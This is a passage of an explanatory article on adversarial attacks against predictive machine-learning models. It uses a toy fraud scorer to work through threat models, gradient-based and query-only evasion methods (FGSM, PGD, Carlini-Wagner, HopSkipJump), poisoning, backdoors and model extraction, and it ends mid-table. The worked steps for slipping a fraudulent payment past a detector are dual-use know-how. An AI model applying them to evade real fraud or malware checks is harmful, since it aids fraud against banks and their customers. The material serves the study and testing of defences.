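# Adversarial attacks on predictive machine-learning models: evasion, poisoning, extraction and how to test for them

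## What is a predictive model, and who might attack it?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of the defences against them. It differs from ordinary computer security because the attacks exploit the way these systems learn their behaviour from data. For example, a spammer can reword a message until it gets through a spam filter, without exploiting a bug in the filter's code or breaking into a server.

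A predictive model takes an input and outputs a class, a score or a number. A malware detector labels a file malicious or harmless, a credit model rates the risk that a borrower will default, and a face matcher measures the similarity between two photographs. Generative models, such as large language models and image generators, produce new content. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes much the same distinction. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from its project on security controls for AI, lists predictive uses that include recommendation, classification, résumé review and credit underwriting. A draft outline for the same project (NIST, 2026) uses two examples, a model that predicts equipment failure from sensor data and one that screens job applicants. Readers may also see the term "predictive SI", because an executive order of September 2026 directed US agencies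 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is the COSAiS project under its new name.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) instead separates predictive from generative models by how developers train them. Under this definition, developers build a predictive model for a single task, almost always by supervised learning, which means training on examples labelled with the right answer. They train a generative model by self-supervision, for instance by hiding words in a text and having the model fill them in, without a particular use in mind. The two definitions usually classify a model the same way, but they differ on a language model that someone has trained further to sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Its output is a class,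 which makes it predictive by the first definition, but Wang and colleagues count it as generative because it relies on the general-purpose representation from its first training. For security, the output seems the better guide, because an attacker can try to flip the class, or collect enough classes to copy the model, however developers first trained it. The first training still matters in one respect, since an organisation that uses the model inherits anything that somebody planted in the base model.

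Predictive systems still dominated the majority of industrial applications in March 2025, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST report that supplies most of the terms below. The report gave no figure for this, and surveys of the finance industry suggest that the claim may be dating quickly. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative systems, made up only 17% of AI use cases. Two years later, respondents to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) reported that generative and agentic AI (systems that take actions with little supervision) were more widely used than supervised learning. The Cambridge report offers lower barriers to adoption as a possible reason, and most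 of the leading uses it found were in the back office. A bank that buys a writing assistant can still use a predictive model to score fraud, and a ranking of techniques by how widely firms use them does not measure how many decisions each technique makes. NIST's statement therefore remains plausible for decisions about payments, loans and files, though it looks out of date as a description of where financial firms now report using AI.

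### A small fraud scorer

The basic terms are easiest to learn on a model small enough to work by hand. Suppose a bank wants to stop fraudulent payments and describes each payment by three numbers, its features:

- x₁, the size of the payment as a multiple of the customer's usual payment
- x₂, the age of the account in years
- x₃, the number of new payees the customer has added today

The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

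z = 1.2x₁ − 0.8x₂ + 1.0x₃ − 1.0

The sum z is the score. Large payments and new payees push it up, and every year of account age pulls it down by 0.8. A standard formula, the logistic function, turns the score into a probability of fraud:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A payment of twice the usual size from a six-month-old account with one new payee added today has the inputs (2, 0.5, 1). Its score is 2.4 − 0.4 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 2.0, which gives a fraud probability of 0.88. A payment of the usual size from a five-year-old account with no new payees scores −3.8, which gives a probability of about 0.02.

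The bank sets a decision threshold to block any payment with a z of 0 or more, which is equivalent to a probability of at least 0.5, so it blocks the first payment and allows the second. A lower threshold would catch more fraud but also block more legitimate payments. The payments that score exactly 0 form the decision boundary. In this model the boundary is a flat plane. A neural network stacks many layers of such sums with a non-linear step between them, so its boundary can curve in complicated ways. Most attacks on a deployed model involve moving an input across the boundary or finding out where it lies.

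The weights come from training. The bank gathers past payments whose outcome it knows and labels each one y = 1 for fraud or y = 0 for honest. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. For a logistic model, the usual loss is −ln(p) when the payment was fraud and −ln(1 − p) when it was honest. For the payment (2, 0.5, 1), the loss is 0.13 if the payment was fraud, because the model was nearly right, and 2.13 if it was honest. Training searches for the weights that make the average loss over all examples as small as possible.

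The gradient gives the direction for the search. It is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is how fast the loss changes when that weight moves a little and the others stay fixed. For the logistic model, the slope for a weight is (p − y) times the feature it multiplies. If the payment (2, 0.5, 1) was fraud, p − y is −0.12 and the three slopes are −0.24, −0.06 and −0.12. All are negative, so raising any of the weights lowers the loss. The training program moves each weight a small distance in the direction opposite to its slope. With a step of one tenth of the slope, the weight on payment size goes from 1.2 to 1.224, and the constant and the other weights rise by smaller amounts. The same payment now scores 2.07, and its fraud probability rises from 0.88 to 0.89. Training repeats this over many examples until the loss stops falling. Neural networks with millions of weights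 train on the same principle, but each slope takes a longer calculation.

The calculation also works on the features. With the weights fixed, the slopes of the score z are 1.2 for payment size, −0.8 for account age and 1.0 for new payees. Each slope is the amount z changes when that feature increases by one unit. Developers use slopes to correct the weights. An attacker who can compute them for the features learns which features are worth changing.

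After training, the organisation deploys the model to score new, unlabelled payments. NIST adds a maintenance stage, in which the organisation updates the model using later outcomes. NIST's example hiring model takes in the results of interviews and hires. Maintenance lets outsiders influence training again, because new payments and applications become part of later training data.

### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

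A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can do and knows. Without one, a claim that the fraud scorer is secure is too vague, since the scorer might withstand a thief with a stolen card but not a contractor who can edit the training data. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive systems by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack takes place. They list attacks on generative systems separately.

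The NIST report recognises three attacker goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker denies other people timely and reliable service, perhaps by corrupting the scorer until it blocks so many honest payments that the bank has to turn it off. An integrity violation makes the model produce the output the attacker wants, so that the fraudulent payment goes through. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model itself. "Privacy" here is broader than in everyday use. Security engineers would normally class model theft as a confidentiality problem, but researchers on adversarial machine learning have tended to put it under privacy, and the report follows them.

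Six capabilities describe what the attacker can do. The right-hand column applies each to the fraud scorer.

| Capability | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or alters some of the training examples | A fraudster makes payments that will enter the next training set |
| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | A supplier delivers a model with doctored weights |
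| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs to the model in use | A fraudster picks the size and timing of a payment |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels of training examples | The bank's own investigators decide which payments were fraud |
| Source code control | The attacker changes the learning algorithm or a library it relies on | Someone tampers with an open-source package that the bank uses |
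| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and sees the outputs | A customer makes test payments and notes which ones the bank blocks |

Unlike the other items on the list, the label limit restricts the attacker. It is included because it separates ordinary poisoning from clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies training examples and somebody else labels them correctly. Attackers also rarely have complete control over inputs. The fraudster can reduce a payment immediately but has to wait for the account to age.

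Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data, the architecture and the training settings. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case to see how the system performs against the strongest possible opponent. Vassilev and colleagues extend it to knowledge of the defences, which is what makes an attack adaptive. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and works through the same interface as any other user, which is why the NIST report calls these attacks the most practical. Gray-box attackers fall in between, such as a former employee of the bank who remembers the three features but not the weights. In finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, this partial knowledge can help an attacker a great deal, because the organisation's software turns raw records into features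 before the model receives them, and an outsider has to guess how.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a deployed model so that the model makes a wrong decision, which is an integrity violation. The attacker must control the input, and query access helps if they cannot see inside the model. Anyone who gains from a wrong decision might try evasion, and fraudsters and scammers have done so outside the laboratory.

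Poisoning attacks happen during training and can target either a model's integrity or its availability. Possible attackers include people whose behaviour becomes training data, suppliers of data or models, and insiders. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that takes effect only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attacker therefore has to plant the trigger in the training data and present it again at deployment. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other attack in the literature that needs control of both training and test data. When a company outsources training, an attacker can also compromise the model by controlling the source code.

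Model extraction counts as a privacy compromise and can work through query access alone. A competitor might want a copy of the model to avoid the cost of gathering and labelling data. A fraudster might want one as a surrogate, a stand-in on which to practise evasion without alerting the bank. Attackers can also use query access to compromise the privacy of the training data, for instance by inferring whether it included a particular customer's record. One person may well combine several of these attacks, so a threat model that treats each in isolation can understate the danger.

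Energy-latency attacks fit less neatly into the trio. They target availability, but the attacker corrupts nothing and needs only black-box query access. The attacker sends inputs that cancel the savings from hardware and model optimisation, so each answer takes longer and uses far more energy. Vassilev and colleagues report such attacks on neural networks across many tasks in computer vision and language processing. The fraud scorer is barely vulnerable, because it does the same three multiplications for every payment. Models are more vulnerable when the amount of computation depends on the input.

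### From spam filters to neural networks

Research on these attacks began with much simpler models than today's. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and separately Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that spammers could evade filters built on linear classifiers, which add up weighted features just as the fraud scorer does. Words typical of honest mail lower the score, so a spammer can add some of them without changing the sales pitch. The first poisoning attacks followed in 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. In 2013 two groups, one around Battista Biggio and the other around Christian Szegedy, independently used gradients to find damaging changes to inputs, and Szegedy's group showed that the method worked on deep neural networks for classifying images. The neural-network results were new because the changes were so small that a person looking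 at the altered image would often notice nothing. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of this research, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) point to a 2007 workshop that had already brought machine-learning and security researchers together on the subject. They call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, a date many people use because so much work followed once Szegedy's results became widely known.

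## How can a small change to an input make a model decide wrongly?

Researchers write evasion as an optimisation problem, a search for an affordable change that carries the input across the decision boundary. The attacker may fix a perturbation budget ε and look for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y its true label, δ the change and L the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. Alternatively, the attacker may choose a wrong answer t and look for the smallest change that produces it:

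minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t

where C is the class the model assigns. An attack is targeted if it aims at one particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do. A fraud scorer has only two classes, so for it the distinction disappears.

The double bars stand for a distance, and the choice of distance determines which changes count as small. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three distances that most researchers use. The table applies them to the blocked payment (2, 0.5, 1), which scores z = 2.0.

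| Distance | What it measures | Smallest change that brings z to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | The largest change to any one feature | Move all three features by 0.67 |
| L₂ | The straight-line distance | Move them by −0.78, +0.52 and −0.65, a distance of 1.14 |
| L₀ | The number of features changed | Change one feature, for instance by cutting the payment size by 1.67 |

The L∞ row is the easiest to check. The fraudster shifts every feature by the same amount e against its weight, so payment size and new payees go down and account age goes up. The score becomes

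z = 2.0 − 1.2e − 0.8e − 1.0e = 2.0 − 3.0e

With e = 0.67, the score is −0.01 and the bank lets the payment through. The calculation doesn't account for whether the fraudster could really make these changes; for example, nobody can add a third of a payee.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a formula that makes the same kind of shift on any model with a gradient:

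x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. Every input therefore moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This makes sense even for inputs with a shallow slope, because an L∞ budget limits each input separately, so moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move. For the fraudulent payment, the slope for each feature is (p − y) times its weight, which gives −0.14, +0.10 and −0.12. The signs are minus, plus and minus, which produce the same shift as before.

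On a logistic model, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is exact: no other change within the L∞ budget increases the loss more. On a neural network it is an approximation, but it is fast, because it needs only one gradient per image. The earlier method from Szegedy's group had to solve a slow optimisation problem for each image.

The fraud scorer requires a large shift, 0.67 in every feature, because it has only three features. Suppose instead that a model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and an input scores 2.0. Shifting each feature by 0.02 against its weight lowers the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2.0, which is enough to reach the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a shift of ε across n inputs with an average weight of size m moves the score by ε·m·n, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than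 ε. An attacker can therefore move an image's score a long way by changing thousands of pixels slightly.

The attacker has to choose the direction of each shift, however. If each of the 1,000 features moved by 0.02 in a random direction, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.06. A model can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail against an attacker who uses shifts of the same size.

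Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper. The attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a logistic model that distinguished 3s from 7s. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, so high confidence doesn't show that an input is genuine.

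### Projected gradient descent

FGSM can fail on a curved model because it assumes that the slope at the starting point holds all the way to the edge of the budget. For example, suppose a model's score depends on one feature as s = 4x² − 2x + 0.2, and its decision boundary is at s = 0. The input starts at x = 0, and the attacker has a budget of 0.5. The score starts at 0.2 with a slope of −2, so FGSM raises x by the full 0.5. The curve turns upwards before that point, so the score ends back at 0.2. An attacker who moves 0.1 at a time and recalculates the slope after each step crosses the boundary in two steps, with a score of −0.04.

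Projected gradient descent (PGD) is this stepwise method with a rule for staying inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

The attacker takes a step of size α, then applies the projection Π, which moves any value that exceeds the budget to the nearest permitted one. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may restart several times in case one run gets stuck.

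Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD on a network they had trained to resist attack. The network classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and was correct on 87.3% of the unaltered test images. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual 0–255 scale. FGSM reduced accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD reduced it to 50.0%, and twenty steps reduced it to 45.8%. Testing with FGSM alone would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

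They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs reached many different altered images but very similar values of the loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They did not prove this, and in their MNIST tests, using more steps and starts still made PGD stronger, with accuracy under attack falling from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack may yet be found. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

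### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner worked on the other form of the problem, the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. A gradient method cannot handle the condition C(x + δ) = t directly, because the class does not change at all until the input crosses the boundary and then changes at once. They replaced it with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

The function f is positive while the model scores another class above class t, and it reaches zero when t ties for the highest score. The constant c sets the weight of this penalty relative to the distance. If c is too small, the input never crosses the boundary, and if it is too large, the search crosses the boundary without keeping the distance small. The attacker finds a good value by binary search, halving the range of c after each attempt.

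Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f and found that the best produced changes about a third the size of the worst. One of the most effective was

f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the raw score of class i before the model turns the scores into probabilities. The inner part is the lead that the strongest rival class holds over t. The margin κ tells the search how far past the boundary to continue. For the fraud scorer, the lead of "fraud" over "honest" is z itself. With κ = 1 the fraudster keeps going until z = −1, which takes a shift of e = 1.0 instead of 0.67.

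The worst choice of f was the ordinary training loss, which earlier attackers had used. When a model is very sure of its answer, small changes to the input barely affect the probability of any other class, so the slope gives little guidance. Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the altered one, and no single value of c suits both. Their attack used raw scores, which do not flatten out like this, so it also worked on networks protected by defensive distillation, which had stopped earlier attacks largely by making the slope vanish.

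They also kept pixel values valid by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every w. The attacker can therefore search over w freely, without clipping pixel values back into range.

The table gives their results for targeted attacks under the L∞ distance, with the target class picked at random. Each cell shows the success rate and the largest change to any pixel, averaged over the successful attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

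| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42%, 0.26 | 51%, 0.029 | 2%, 0.064 |
| FGSM in repeated small steps | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.014 | 99%, 0.01 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100%, 0.16 | 100%, 0.013 | 100%, 0.006 |

Most of the gain comes from taking many steps. The new objective helps more under L₂ than it does here. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed L₂ changes of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, the best earlier method, when both could aim for whichever wrong class was easiest to reach.

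Stronger attacks need more computation. FGSM needs one gradient per image. The 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 needs 20, and the most thorough MNIST test by Mądry and colleagues needed 2,000. When Carlini and Wagner compared their seven objectives, they allowed 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or up to 200,000 gradients per image, although the search usually came close to its final result within the first 1,000 steps. Even so, no attack they ran took more than a few minutes per image on 2016 hardware, so computing time is a small obstacle for an attacker who has the model.

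### Why are models vulnerable in this way?

The attacks find a damaging direction, but they don't explain why one exists in a model that handles ordinary inputs well. Szegedy's group suspected that deep networks were too irregular and had pockets of error scattered between the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks behave too much like the linear model with 1,000 features. Designers choose near-linear building blocks because they are easy to train, but these blocks also let small shifts add up across many inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily in the FGSM direction, the raw class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the model gave wrong answers over long stretches of the path rather than in isolated pockets.

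The linear account may also explain transfer. Two models that learn the same task should end up with similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that causes errors in one will probably cause errors in the other. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A third model, built from strongly non-linear units, matched the deep network only 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. The researchers accepted that their hypothesis did not explain every mistake.

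A later measurement counts against the strict version of the theory. Many networks consist of many flat pieces joined at bends, and under that version an image and its altered copy would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the FGSM direction crosses more bends than a random direction does. But a path with many slight bends can still be close to straight. Carlini and Wagner tracked the target class's raw score from 1,000 original images to their altered versions and found that it had a correlation above 0.9 with a straight line. Both results are consistent with the loose version of the theory, but that version does not explain why training gives so much weight to patterns that people cannot see.

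Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that those patterns help to predict the label. By a feature they mean any function f of the input, such as how furry an image looks, and not just one entry in a table. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst change within the budget:

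E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a feature agrees with the label by 0.1 on average, and an attacker can always push it 0.2 the wrong way. Its agreement under attack is then −0.1, so a feature that helps the model classify ordinary inputs makes a wrong answer more likely on altered ones. Ordinary training uses any feature that helps predict the label, so the model learns to rely on both robust and non-robust features.

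In one experiment, researchers took each training image, chose a new class at random and altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then labelled it with the new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures nonetheless classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. It could only have learned this from the alterations, so the alterations must have contained real information about the new classes.

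In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way also showed considerable resistance. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not just on the training method. The theory also explains why attacks transfer between models, since separately trained models will pick up the same useful but fragile patterns.

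Fragile features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a new network cannot learn anything that carries over to ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one particular set of weights. Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called features, since a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone if they were as useful as natural features.

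The dispute affects whether developers can expect to make a model resistant without losing accuracy. They might be able to if adversarial examples are bugs. But if the examples come from useful features, a resistant model will be less accurate on ordinary inputs because it can't use some of the information that helps with them.

Two more recent theories look at how networks store and separate concepts. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. A small change to one feature then disturbs others. In toy models, changing the amount of overlap changed robustness, and training for robustness changed the overlap. In ResNet18, a real image network, they showed only the second effect, so the evidence that overlap causes vulnerability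 comes from the toy models. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that training against attacks penalizes fragile features, both because the attacker can flip them and because they interfere with their neighbours, so the network drops them and has fewer features to pack in.

Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that a standard network confidently classified as cats varied in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas photographs of cats vary in roughly 10 to 20. Most of the images in the network's set look like noise to a person. A set that fills nearly the whole space will lie close to any image, including a photograph of a dog. Across 18 networks, those more resistant to attack had sets of lower dimension, as the theory predicts.

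High dimension may explain why the wrong class is nearby, but the correlation across networks does not establish the cause, and the simplified geometric model does not bring the wrong class near enough. In that model, raising the dimension of the set cuts its squared distance from a random point from about 500 to about 50. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per value allows a squared distance of only about 3.

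Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that the field had no consensus on the mechanism. The theories are compatible with one another. The strongest evidence comes from the experiment with mislabelled images, which shows that useful but fragile features are at least part of the cause.

### Attacks without access to the model

A fraudster outside the bank cannot calculate the model's gradient, but can estimate it if the system returns a score. *Prior Convictions* (2018) treats black-box evasion as a problem of gradient estimation. PGD can then use the estimate to find a small change to the input that makes the model decide wrongly.

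Suppose the bank's system returned the probability of fraud. The payment (2, 0.5, 1) gets 0.881. If the fraudster raises the payment size by 0.1, the probability becomes 0.893. The formula z = ln(p / (1 − p)) converts these probabilities back to scores of 2.00 and 2.12. The score rose by 0.12 for a change of 0.1, so the weight on payment size must be 1.2. Two more queries reveal the other two weights, so four queries give the complete gradient.

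This method needs one query per input plus one to start from. The ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 268,203 numbers, so a single gradient would cost more than a quarter of a million queries and twenty steps of PGD more than five million. Attackers therefore change all the inputs at once. They pick a random direction u, query the model a little way along it and a little way back, and multiply u by the difference in score. The average over many random directions approximates the gradient:

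g ≈ (1 / 2σk) · Σ [s(x + σuᵢ) − s(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where s is the score, σ the size of the nudge and k the number of directions. A rough estimate is enough, because the attacker only needs a direction that mostly points the right way. Further savings come from guessing at the structure of the gradient. Neighbouring pixels, for instance, tend to have similar slopes.

Many systems return only a decision, which a small change to the input usually doesn't alter. Decision-based attacks therefore start from an input that the model already classifies the way the attacker wants, and move it towards the input the attacker cares about. The fraudster could start with the payment (1, 5, 0), which the bank allows, and move towards (2, 0.5, 1), which it blocks. Testing the midpoint between them, then repeatedly the midpoint of whichever half contains the boundary, locates the crossing to within a thousandth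 of the line's length in ten queries. It lies at about (1.66, 2.05, 0.66), a distance of 1.63 from the payment the fraudster wants to make.

That is further than necessary, since the nearest point on the boundary is only 1.14 away. The Boundary Attack reduces the distance with a random walk. The attacker proposes a small random move that also brings the input a little closer to the goal, keeps it if the model still gives the desired answer, and otherwise tries again. HopSkipJump uses fewer queries. The attacker starts from a point on the boundary, sends a batch of inputs with small random changes, and notes which ones the bank blocks. The average of the blocked changes minus the average of the allowed ones points towards the blocked side, which gives the slope of the boundary. The attacker steps away from the blocked side, searches for the boundary again on the line towards the goal, and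 repeats.

These attacks are limited mainly by the number of queries they need. The NIST report says that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000, and cites one study of attacks that use Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing each query based on the results of earlier ones. It doesn't give a success rate or perturbation budget with that figure, and an attacker with a larger perturbation budget needs fewer queries. The difficulty of making 1,000 queries depends on the system. Someone with a copy of a malware scanner can run them overnight, but 1,000 test payments from one account would attract attention.

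In a transfer attack, the attacker uses white-box methods to prepare an input on a surrogate model, then sends only the finished input to the target. The surrogate can be trained on similar data, which requires no queries to the target, or on the target's own answers. Success depends heavily on how closely the surrogate matches the target. Mądry and colleagues used seven-step PGD to attack their resistant CIFAR-10 network, which was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under attacks calculated on the network itself, 64.2% under attacks from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% under attacks from a copy with ordinary training. An ordinary surrogate is therefore a poor choice for attacking a hardened target. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that attacks on digit classifiers transferred less well from an ordinary model to a hardened one, causing 19.6% errors,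 than from the hardened model to the ordinary one, where they caused 40.9%.

Attackers can make transfer more likely by preparing an input against several surrogates at once, or by raising κ so that the input lands well past the boundary. The NIST report says that the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity both affect transfer. It also describes universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors when added to most images and that carry over between networks. An attacker can reuse such a pattern without further calculation.

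### Models without gradients

Many models for tabular data, such as payments and loan applications, are tree ensembles. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features and ends in a number, and the ensemble adds up the numbers. Suppose the bank replaced its scorer with three one-question trees and blocked any total of 0 or more:

- Payment size above 1.5: add 1.0, otherwise subtract 0.5
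- Account age below 1: add 0.8, otherwise subtract 0.6
- New payees above 0.5: add 0.7, otherwise subtract 0.4

The payment (2, 0.5, 1) scores a total of 2.5. Lowering the payment size from 2 to 1.6 doesn't change the total, so the slope is zero and FGSM has no gradient to follow. But an attacker who can read the trees can still find the thresholds where the total changes. Crossing the first threshold lowers the total to 1.0, and crossing the second as well lowers it to −0.4. A payment of 1.5 times the usual size from a one-year-old account therefore gets through. No feature changes by more than 0.5, whereas the same fraudster needed a change of 0.67 against the linear scorer.

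With three thresholds there are eight combinations to check. Hundreds of deep trees have far too many to check one by one, but the attacker can represent each threshold as a yes-or-no variable and use an integer-programming solver to search for the smallest change that produces the desired total. The search can take very long in the worst case, so the attacker may settle for a small change that isn't necessarily the smallest.

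Attackers who can't see inside a tree model can still use decision-based attacks, which work much as they do on neural networks because they need only the model's final answer. Score-based attacks need larger changes to the input, big enough to cross some of the trees' thresholds. An attacker can also train a neural network as a surrogate, use its gradients to craft an adversarial input, and hope that this input also fools the tree model.

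### Forecasts and uncertainty

A model that outputs a number has no decision boundary to cross, so a successful attack is harder to define. If z were itself the forecast, a shift of 0.1 in every feature would lower it by 0.3, and whether that counts as success would depend on what the attacker wanted. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) lets the attacker choose a target value and measures success by how close the forecast comes to it.

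The models they attack are Bayesian. Such a model keeps many plausible sets of weights, each counted according to how well it fits the data, and so produces a whole distribution of possible answers. Its average serves as the forecast and its spread shows how unsure the model is. The attacker's problem for the forecast is

minimise ‖E[g(x′, y)] − G*‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where g is the quantity of interest, such as a price or a profit, E is its average over the model's distribution and G* is the target. Since most of these models have no exact formula for the average, the attacker estimates it and its gradient from random samples, takes a step and projects back into the budget. This is PGD with a sampled gradient.

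Arce and colleagues tried to push the forecasts of three linear models to twice the average value in the training data. With a budget of 0.2, the typical distance from that target fell from 2.27 to 0.36 for Californian house prices, but only from 5.96 to 4.94 for the heating needs of buildings. The budget is an L₂ distance across all the features together, so 0.2 may be a trivial change in one data set and an impossible one in another.

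An attacker can also make the model's whole predictive distribution resemble a false one. In one test, a winery reports slightly altered chemical measurements to a rating agency that uses a small Bayesian neural network. With a perturbation budget of 0.7, the attack raises the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeds 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9.

Uncertainty itself is harder to move in some places than in others. In a Bayesian linear model with known noise, the variance of a prediction is

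xᵀΛ⁻¹x + σ²

The term σ² is the noise in the outcome, which no change to the input affects. The other term grows as the input moves away from the training data, so an attacker can make the prediction less certain only by moving the input farther from that data. Arce and colleagues found that this took large changes when the input started in the middle of the data.

Uncertainty was much easier to manipulate in a network that classified handwritten digits. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of one class and greatest when it considers all classes equally likely. Without an attack, the network had low entropy on digits and high entropy on images of letters, which it had never seen, so a user could set aside the uncertain cases. An attack with a budget of 0.5 almost removed the difference. When the researchers kept only the images the network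 seemed most certain about, its accuracy fell sharply. Raising the entropy on digits was easier than lowering it on letters. If the same holds for fraud models, flooding a bank's review team with doubtful payments would be easier than making a strange payment look routine.

Against the winery's rating model, an attacker who had the training data but not the network's design did almost as well as one who had both. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker who knew only the seven most informative of the eleven measurements missed the target value of 3 by 0.43 on average, while one who knew only the seven least informative missed it by 1.36. The networks were tiny, with one hidden layer of three neurons for the wine and two layers of ten for the digits, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

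## What limits an attacker when the input is a payment, a program or a road sign?

The attacks described so far change the numbers that a model receives. An outside attacker usually has to change a real object, such as a payment, a program file or a metal sign, and the organisation's own software or cameras then turn that object into numbers. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the numbers the feature space and the real objects the problem space. A feature mapping φ connects the two:

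φ(o) = x

where o is the object and x its list of features. An attacker who has calculated a good change δ now needs an object whose features are x + δ. For software there is usually no way to run the mapping backwards. A detector might record which permissions an Android app requests and which web addresses it contains, but no formula turns an altered list of permissions and addresses into a working app. The mapping has no gradient either, so the attacker can't follow a slope from the model's score back to the program. Digital images are much easier, because the attacker can change each pixel independently.

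Let T be whatever the attacker does to the object. The result is

φ(T(o)) = x + δ + η

The extra term η stands for side-effect features, which change only because the altered object has to remain valid. For example, an attacker who copies one function call into an app must also copy the code that the call depends on, and the detector analyzes all of it. Side effects can raise or lower the score, and the attacker often can't calculate them in advance. The attacker can leave some room for them by aiming well past the decision boundary, as the margin κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack allows.

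Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that a feasible attack must meet. The table applies each to three kinds of object.

| Condition | Payment | Program | Road sign |
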